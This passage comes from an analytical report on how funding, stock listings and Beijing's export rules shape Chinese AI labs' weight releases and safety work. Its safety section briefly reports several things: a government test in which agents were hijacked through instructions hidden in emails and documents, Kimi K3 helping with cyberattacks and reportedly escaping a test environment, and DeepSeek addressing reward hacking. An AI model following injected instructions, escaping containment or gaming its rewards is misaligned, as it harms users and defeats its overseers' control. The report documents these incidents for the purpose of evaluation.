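| MiniMax: listing, January 2026 | Before: M2 (October 2025) | Open | MIT | None |
| | After: M2.5 (February 2026) | Open | Modified MIT | A few days at most |
| | After: M4 (December 2026) | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Alibaba: no comparable event | Qwen3-Max (September 2025) | Closed | None | Not published |
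| | Qwen3.8-Max (by August 2026) | Open version | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

The entries for DeepSeek V4 and Qwen3.8-Max come from 荣 (2026), *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*. Those for GLM, MiniMax, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-Max are based on general accounts of the releases and are unconfirmed.

On this evidence, neither listed lab closed its models after going public, but MiniMax may have become more restrictive. It reportedly published the weights of M2.7, a spring 2026 model, some weeks after launch, under a license that requires permission for commercial use. If that's right, it fits the prediction that public shareholders make a lab more reluctant to give away models it could sell. M4 will be a better test because it is MiniMax's most important release since the listing.

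Ownership does not seem to decide whether a company publishes its models. Alibaba kept its largest model closed in 2025 and published a version of an even larger one in 2026, with no comparable change in who owned the company. Baidu is also a listed company, with the same sort of shareholders and a big cloud business that profits from hosted models, but it made the opposite choice in the same year. 荣 reports that its ERNIE 5.0, which has more than 2 trillion parameters, is closed.

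There are far too few cases to tell whether the source of money changes how models are released. Even if listing gave each lab a one-in-three chance of closing its models within a year, there would still be a 44% chance that neither lab did so. The two labs also listed a day apart, so comparing them can't separate the effect of listing from the effects of other changes in 2026.

### Kimi K3: did the money or the model come first?

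Moonshot released its biggest model in the middle of its biggest completed round, so it is tempting to say that one caused the other. The order of events was:

- **By late June 2026:** Moonshot was seeking $1 billion to $2 billion at a valuation of up to $30 billion. It was already preparing a listing, and its annual recurring revenue had reached $300 million.
- **16 July:** It released K3 on its own servers.
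- **Around 19 July:** It stopped taking new consumer subscriptions, and reports emerged that it had asked investors to approve a Hong Kong listing.
- **22 July:** Dina reported that the round would close within days and that another could begin in August.
- **27 July:** Moonshot published K3's weights.
- **By the end of July:** The round closed at $3.5 billion.
- **By early September:** Moonshot had reportedly filed to list.

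K3 can't have prompted Moonshot's fundraising or listing plans, because both came before it. According to *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough*, Moonshot decided the time was right to list when its revenue reached its June level, and was ready to go ahead before K3 came out.

K3 probably helped Moonshot raise more money in its July round, but the valuation barely moved. Moonshot raised 1.75 times the top of its target range, while the pre-money valuation of $31.5 billion was only 5% above the most it had asked for before the launch. The effect on valuation was clearer in the next round, which Moonshot opened at $50 billion, 43% above where the July round had just closed.

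Even this may overstate the launch's effect, because investors negotiating in June could have seen test results or tried K3 privately. In that case, the $30 billion price already reflected the model.

It is harder to say whether the fundraising set the launch date. A lab in the middle of a round has good reason to show investors a strong model, and Moonshot launched with too few servers to meet demand, which could mean it rushed. But labs often underestimate demand, and Moonshot may have launched as soon as K3 was ready. An internal schedule showing that the company moved the date after talking to investors would settle the question. If training finished just before 16 July, that would be evidence that Moonshot launched when the model was ready.

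The gap between K3's launch and the release of its weights also has several possible explanations. For 11 days, anyone who wanted K3 had to get it from Moonshot, which would have been valuable if Moonshot had had the servers to sell more of it. Cloud companies such as Alibaba also needed time to prepare their software. The funding round was reportedly days from closing on 22 July, and Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, which at least suggests that the new investors didn't object.

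Moonshot charged about as much for K3 as Anthropic does for its Sonnet models, well above what other Chinese labs charge. Zhipu raised its prices in early 2026, while it was publishing weights. Open weights should push prices down once enough companies host a model, but when chips are scarce, neither the labs nor those companies can serve everyone.

### How Beijing controls releases without owning shares

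The Straits Times reported that officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu in mid-2026 about limiting overseas access to both closed and open models, though the limits might apply only to future models. One person familiar with the talks said officials also discussed making it a national security offense to steal or leak AI technology.

At a roundtable in May, Chinese legal experts had suggested how such limits might work. Developers would only have to file a form for basic open-source tools, while more advanced ones would go through a security review. The most sensitive frontier models would be unpublished or restricted to domestic use. A journal of China's highest court published a summary of the discussion.

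The consultancy Trivium China (2026) took President Xi Jinping's speech at the World AI Conference in July as a sign that Beijing might put stronger controls on new open-source models and the distribution of weights. One contributor to DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on the conference, found it unclear whether the talk of export controls came from worry about unsafe AI or about know-how leaking abroad.

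The draft rules, released on 16 October, would add 23 AI technologies to China's catalogue of banned and restricted technology exports, according to the commerce ministry's announcement, 商务部 (2026). A company needs a license to export a restricted technology. The table shows how the draft treats a large model on the restricted list, based on the ministry's explanation in Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026).

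| How the model reaches people abroad | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an API, app or website | Outside the rules |
| As a lightweight version on a customer's own device | Outside the rules |
| Through weights that were already public | Outside the rules |
| Through newly published weights | License required, with almost automatic approval |
| On the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | License required, with automatic approval possible |
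| As an unpublished model on a foreign customer's servers | License required |

The draft is much milder than the roundtable's proposal, because it wouldn't ban a model from publication just for being powerful. It would still ban the export of models trained on what the government classes as "core data", and of some high-performance agents built for defense and other sensitive uses. In 凤凰网's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the ministry said it had consulted the main companies and would take outdated technologies off the list.

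Press reports put the size limit for unrestricted large models at 2 trillion parameters (财新网, *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术*, 2026; 荣 and Stan, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, 2026), but they differ on whether a model with exactly 2 trillion is restricted. The number is probably right, although the main text of the official announcement doesn't give it and leaves the technical details to an annex.

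A model can also qualify by using 10²⁶ operations in training or by ranking among the world's ten most capable. 荣 reports that meeting any one of the three conditions is enough. The training condition is the least likely to matter soon. By the usual estimate, a model that uses 60 billion parameters per token would need about 280 trillion training tokens to reach that threshold, nearly 19 times as many as DeepSeek used for V3.

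The ranking condition gives officials the most discretion, since the result depends on which test they use and how good competing models are. DeepSeek V4's largest version has 1.6 trillion parameters, below the limit, but 荣 says it ranks in the top ten. The weights of that model, Kimi K3, and the open version of Qwen3.8-Max are already public, so the rules wouldn't affect them, but the rules would probably apply to their successors.

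The draft isn't final, but companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since the day it came out. They must name the foreign recipient, the country, the intended use and the expected price. These details are much easier to give for a contract with a foreign company than for weights that anyone can download for free.

On 22 October, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and could now publish models openly and license them abroad. Neither company immediately replied to requests for comment, according to Stan. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out that foreigners could already use DeepSeek's models, so this wasn't the company's first permission to operate abroad.

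The registrations provide a little evidence on whether state shareholding makes a lab comply sooner. MiniMax, whose largest known shareholders are private, registered within six days, while Zhipu, which has much more local government money, doesn't appear in the account. But registration was compulsory for anyone exporting a listed technology, and Zhipu may have had nothing to register. MiniMax also had an obvious reason to hurry, since it earned most of its 2025 revenue abroad and was about to release M4.

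The new rules could be a formality if approval is nearly automatic. But a lab would still have to ask before publishing a restricted model, and the ministry could delay or refuse a release without changing the law. This requirement would apply equally to DeepSeek, whatever its investors' voting rights, and to a lab with no outside investors.

### Other reasons to publish weights

A chip shortage gives a lab a reason, unrelated to its investors, to release a model's weights. Companies that hosted K3 from 27 July could take customers Moonshot lacked the capacity to serve, and each company made the model better known. But a shortage doesn't always lead a lab to release weights. Anthropic, for example, rents chips from a competitor and still keeps Claude closed.

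Another explanation is that foreign businesses don't want to send their data to servers run by a Chinese company. With open weights, a German bank can run Kimi on its own machines or on an American cloud. Moonshot's talks with three American cloud companies fit this explanation. MiniMax's foreign revenue shows that many customers abroad will pay a Chinese company directly, although people who make videos or talk to a companion chatbot may worry less about their data than a bank does. A better test would compare how much foreign businesses use K3 through Moonshot and through other hosts.

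Publishing may also help with recruitment, since researchers like others to use and cite their work. But Tencent still hired one of DeepSeek's main authors, and ByteDance reportedly hired another. Showing that publishing matters to recruitment would require finding researchers who turned down more money from a closed lab.

The remaining explanation is that labs release their weights because they are behind. A lab without the best model can't charge the highest price, so it gives up less by sharing the weights and gains users who might otherwise ignore it. Timing can't distinguish this explanation from the chip shortage, because both pressures began at almost the same time. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Chinese developers faced US limits on advanced chips in October 2022 and the launch of ChatGPT a month later.

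Western companies are a more useful comparison. Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December 2026, presenting it as an American alternative to Chinese models, according to The Rundown AI. The French company Mistral published its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October. Neither company has to overcome foreign customers' distrust of servers in China, and US export controls don't prevent either from getting advanced chips.

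However, Amazon and Mistral are both behind the leaders. On Amazon's own coding test, Ergo passed 65% of tasks and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85%. Amazon also owns a large cloud business, so its release fits the argument about cloud owners as well. Mistral is mainly a model developer, so it is better evidence that a lab can have reason to publish just because it is catching up.

If a Chinese lab takes the lead and still publishes its best model, catching up can't be the whole reason Chinese labs release their weights. Kimi K3 came close to being such a case. Moonshot said K3 beat every rival except Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and it published the weights anyway. By December K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, was the best open-weight model in the world, about three months behind the best closed models by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka's calculation.

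## Does the source of money change safety work?

Zhipu and Alibaba Cloud have very different owners, but they got almost the same score in the latest independent comparison of AI companies' safety practices. DeepSeek scored lower, based on evidence from before its first outside funding round closed. There is no public evidence that any investor has asked a Chinese lab to do more or less safety testing.

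### Two meanings of safety

"AI safety" in China covers two different kinds of work. One is stopping models from producing content that the government forbids. The other is preventing severe harm, such as a model helping someone carry out a cyberattack, and loss of control, in which a model acts against its developers' wishes and they can't stop it. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a company that announces new work on *anquan* could mean either kind.

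Chinese law requires one kind of safety work through its registration rules for public AI services. Concordia AI, a Beijing organization that studies AI safety, reports in *2024 in Review* that 238 systems registered in 2024 and that the process tests for content and discrimination. It compares the process to licensing. Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* describes political requirements as a growing part of the country's technical standards for generative AI. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that parts of the Chinese state's idea of safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies.

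As of June 2026, China had no binding national rule on severe harm from frontier models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). An earlier issue of Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, covered a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank accepted loss of control as a real risk but gave it medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. Officials may since have become more worried. In September 2026, the newsletter reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the combination of AI with biology as risks.

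Political censorship and safety work overlap in practice. The same filter can block political questions and requests for malware, and the same engineers may work on both. This makes staff numbers hard to interpret. Zhipu told the Future of Life Institute that its Safety Center has "10+" technical staff who work on product safety, for example by preventing jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's rules). It didn't list any research on loss of control.

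ByteDance's new safety department has the same problem. It also handles data sourcing, data cleaning and synthetic data for the company's models, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026). Some of its staff may never work on safety in either sense.

### What the four labs have done

The table lists some of the safety work that outsiders can observe. A safety framework is a lab's published rules for how it will test models for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them.

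| Lab | Safety framework | Outside tests | Voluntary commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | None | US and Chinese government institutes | Chinese industry commitments, December 2024 |
| Moonshot | Unconfirmed | US and UK government institutes | Unconfirmed |
| Zhipu | None as of June 2026 | US government institute | Seoul commitments, May 2024 |
| MiniMax | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Seoul commitments, February 2025 |

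Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). The 16 signatories promised to publish safety frameworks, according to South China Morning Post's *China’s Zhipu AI joins 15 tech firms including Google, Microsoft* (2024). These frameworks are supposed to set out when a company would refuse to deploy a model. MLex (2025) reported that MiniMax joined the commitments in February 2025.

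Two years after signing, Zhipu still had not published a framework. It told the Future of Life Institute that it had an internal plan for keeping very advanced AI under control but hadn't published it because the field is changing fast and much remains uncertain. In those two years, city governments became some of its largest investors and it sold shares to the public, but neither change led it to publish the framework it had promised.

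DeepSeek was one of 17 companies that signed Chinese industry commitments on AI safety in December 2024. These closely mirror the Seoul commitments, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* They call for safety teams, rigorous model testing, more transparency and safety research, according to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024). DeepSeek signed while Liang Wenfeng was still funding it, so a lab doesn't need outside investors to make such promises. However, DeepSeek has not published a safety framework.

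Outside tests are better evidence than signed commitments because they measure what a model does. Zhipu says it commissioned no independent tests for dangerous abilities before releasing its flagship model. Most of what outsiders know about the Chinese models' safeguards therefore comes from governments, especially from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST.

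NIST announced that CAISI's 2025 evaluation found DeepSeek's models behind US models in security and performance. By most accounts, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model at the time followed malicious instructions about 12 times as often as agents built on the US models. The evaluation also counted censorship as a shortcoming, which Chinese law requires of DeepSeek. The US Commerce Secretary presented the results as proof that American AI dominates, which is a reason to want someone with less at stake to run the same tests.

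CAISI tested whether attackers could take over an agent using Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, by hiding instructions in emails, calendar events or documents. It tried 31 public attacks and used whichever worked best for each task. CAISI notes that Zhipu had reported no results of its own on this kind of security.

CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. The tests included ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark that measures how well a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. K3 did much worse than the leading US models but better than GLM-5.2, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from helping with attacks.

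The K3 results are not a fair comparison of Chinese and American safeguards. The testers switched off the US models' system-level safeguards, which are on in the public versions, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. They also ran only some of their tests on K3. But K3's failure to refuse matters whatever the US models do. Moonshot published the weights after the test, though it's unclear whether Moonshot knew the results by then. By late October it was curbing Kimi's use for cyberattacks, Concordia AI reported.

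In August 2026 a US security firm reported that K3 had got out of a test environment, but similar incidents have involved models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026).

A Chinese government research institute, CAICT, also tests models, including DeepSeek's. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT has invited companies to register for a new batch of tests. Most of CAICT's published results don't name the companies, so they can't show whether a lab with state investors does better than one without.

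### How investors could affect safety

A lab that is about to raise money has a reason to cut testing short. Suppose a lab wants to raise $3 billion, and releasing a strong new model would raise its pre-money valuation from $35 billion to $50 billion, about as much as Moonshot's valuation rose after K3. If the lab releases the model first, it gives up 5.7% of the company. If it holds the model back for a few more weeks of testing and raises the money first, it gives up 7.9%. The extra 2.2% of the company is worth more than $1 billion at the higher valuation.

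A serious accident just before a listing could cost investors even more than that. They might therefore want careful testing, but mainly for harms that would become known before they sell their shares. A fund that plans to sell next year has little financial reason to worry that someone might misuse a model in 2029.

State investors may be more cautious, because the officials responsible could have to answer for a scandal as well as for lost money. Lawfare makes a similar argument about regulators, predicting that the Communist Party will restrict the release of powerful open models after hackers use them in ways that embarrass it. But officials can also want speed, because a long delay for testing could threaten the prestige a city gains from a lab's listing.

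The government can order tests at any lab, whether or not the state owns shares in it. So if Zhipu became more careful, its state shareholders would deserve credit only if labs without state shareholders stayed less careful.

Most of DeepSeek's investors have no votes, so they can't make Liang hurry or slow down. The five-year lock-up gives the June investors a reason to care about harms as late as 2031, but their contracts give them no known way to act on it. DeepSeek's safety work probably depends mostly on what Liang thinks of it.

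Tencent could still ask for tests if it used DeepSeek's models in its apps, since it would share the blame for the models' output. But it would mostly want tests for harms to its own users, and would have much less reason to check whether a stranger could use the downloaded weights to attack a hospital.

Listing could encourage more testing, since managers need to know about a risk before they can disclose it to shareholders. But a prospectus protects people who buy shares, not everyone a model might harm. A company can truthfully warn investors that its models may cause damage, then release them without testing for that damage. Zhipu's and MiniMax's spending on safety is unconfirmed, so it is hard to say whether listing has changed it.

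Shareholders can also reward a launch on the same day, but managers get no such reward for withholding a dangerous model. Zhipu's shares jumped when it released GLM-5.2, and by then they had risen nearly 820% since the IPO, according to South China Morning Post's *Zhipu AI's stock rockets after Chinese firm makes GLM-5.2 open source*.

### Labs inside China

The best available comparison is the AI Safety Index, which the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, publishes twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence available by 3 June. Each company's overall score is the average of its six area grades, out of a maximum of 4.3. The table shows each company's ownership as of 3 June.

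| Company | Ownership in early June 2026 | Grade, December 2025 | Grade, July 2026 | Score, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Private; independent trust | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Private; nonprofit control | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Listed parent company | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | Listed | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Zhipu | Listed; local state funds | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Listed parent company | D- | D- | 0.87 |
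| xAI | Part of SpaceX | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | Founder | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Private | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

Zhipu and Alibaba Cloud score only 0.01 apart on the index, although Zhipu relied on outside investors and Alibaba pays for its own models. DeepSeek scored lower than both, even though it had no investor to rush it during almost all of the period the index covers. If outside money were the main obstacle to safety work, DeepSeek should have come first.

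But DeepSeek's low score may partly reflect how little it publishes. Zhipu answered the Future of Life Institute's survey, while DeepSeek and Alibaba didn't. The institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor safety work from poor disclosure, and it can't check what companies report about themselves. All three Chinese companies got an F in risk assessment and in preparation for extreme risks from future AI. Zhipu and Alibaba did better than DeepSeek on current harms, where the grade relies heavily on benchmark tests of the models.

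Zhipu's grade in the index fell from D to D- in the first edition after its IPO, but DeepSeek's fell further without an IPO, and Alibaba's didn't change. Zhipu's fall is therefore weak evidence that public shareholders made it less careful. The institute also added indicators on serious incidents and military use between the two editions, so the grades aren't fully comparable.

The index omits Moonshot, which was raising private money every couple of months, and MiniMax, the listed lab with hardly any known state money. An index that covered all four labs would be much more useful for separating the effects of listing from those of state ownership.

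Zhipu's handling of GLM-5.3 is the clearest case of a Chinese lab holding something back for safety. Zhipu launched the model on 14 August 2026 but delayed releasing the weights because of cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the model was nearly as good at hacking as US models, and that Zhipu acknowledged it couldn't control how people changed the weights once they were public. Zhipu also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs with a GLM model.

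Zhipu's stock market listing doesn't seem to explain the contrast with Moonshot, which is private and published K3's weights after 11 days without giving any such reason. Zhipu was already listed when it released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model in June, and its shareholders hadn't changed much by August. The model's ability to hack had changed, and perhaps so had the attention it would get from governments.

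As with K3, the delay also had a commercial benefit, because customers could get the model only from the lab until the weights came out. A lab might delay release to protect the public or to protect its sales, so the best evidence of a safety motive would be that Zhipu used the time to test the model further or give software maintainers a chance to fix flaws.

### Chinese and US labs

The five US companies in the index average 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74. Ownership is a poor explanation for the gap, because companies with similar owners can score very differently. Google DeepMind and Alibaba Cloud both belong to large listed internet companies with cloud businesses, but DeepMind's score is more than twice as high. Anthropic and xAI, both US companies, differ by 2.01 points, nearly double the gap between the two countries' averages.

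Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies with separate bodies to protect their missions, came first and second, as supporters of such bodies would expect. But DeepMind was close behind OpenAI, and the reviewers found it unclear which body inside DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement.

Whether a company has published a safety framework correlates much more closely with its nationality than with its ownership. All five US companies have published one, whether they are private, listed or part of a larger company, and none of the three Chinese companies has. Mistral, which is French, hasn't published one either, so the lack of a framework isn't unique to China.

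A framework can also be weak. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that xAI's had no procedure linking failed tests to release decisions. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. These companies have very different owners, and several now make a pause depend on what competitors do, which suggests that competition can weaken safety commitments regardless of who funds the lab.

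### Regulation, size and distance from the frontier

US companies updated their frameworks as legal deadlines approached in US states and the European Union. Chinese companies had no equivalent national rule, and the institute's reviewers thought the grades of Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek mostly reflected Chinese regulation. If Beijing required frameworks, all of the labs might publish them within months, including those with no state money. Regulation can't explain everything, however, since Mistral hasn't yet published a framework despite European rules.

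Company size is another possible cause. If Zhipu's safety engineers cost $200,000 a year each, ten would cost $2 million, or 0.4% of its 2025 research spending, and thirty would cost 1.3%, excluding the computing they use. A team of 100 would cost $20 million, or 4% of Zhipu's research budget and 8% of MiniMax's, but a trivial amount for Anthropic.

The US labs don't publish enough to calculate what share of their research spending goes to safety. In the index's survey, Anthropic and OpenAI named several safety research teams but didn't say how many people work on them.

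Safety tests also need computing power, which Chinese labs are short of. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes this shortage as a limit on safety evaluation too. According to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026), leading Chinese AI founders think the shortage has put the country about two years behind the United States. An investor who supplied more servers might therefore do more for safety than one who asked for a safety framework, as long as the lab didn't use all the servers to train a bigger model.

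A lab behind the frontier may also see less need for testing. If an American model with the same abilities has been available for months without a disaster, releasing a similar one seems less risky. This reasoning is weaker for open weights, because a lab that has published its weights can't change the safeguards or cut off a user, as the American company can. It also stops applying as the lab catches up.

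Some Chinese labs seem to be taking more precautions as their models become more capable. In August 2026, Concordia AI reported that its risk indices for frontier models had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Zhipu delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights that month, and by October Moonshot was restricting the use of its models for cyberattacks. The two labs have different investors, so their models' growing abilities are a simpler explanation for these precautions than a change in funding.

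DeepSeek will help show how much a shortage of money matters. It has raised 155 billion yuan since the cutoff date for the evidence behind its F grade, so it can easily afford a large safety team and outside tests. If it still has no safety framework by the end of 2027, lack of money won't be a good explanation. In October Concordia described how DeepSeek was dealing with reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing its task.
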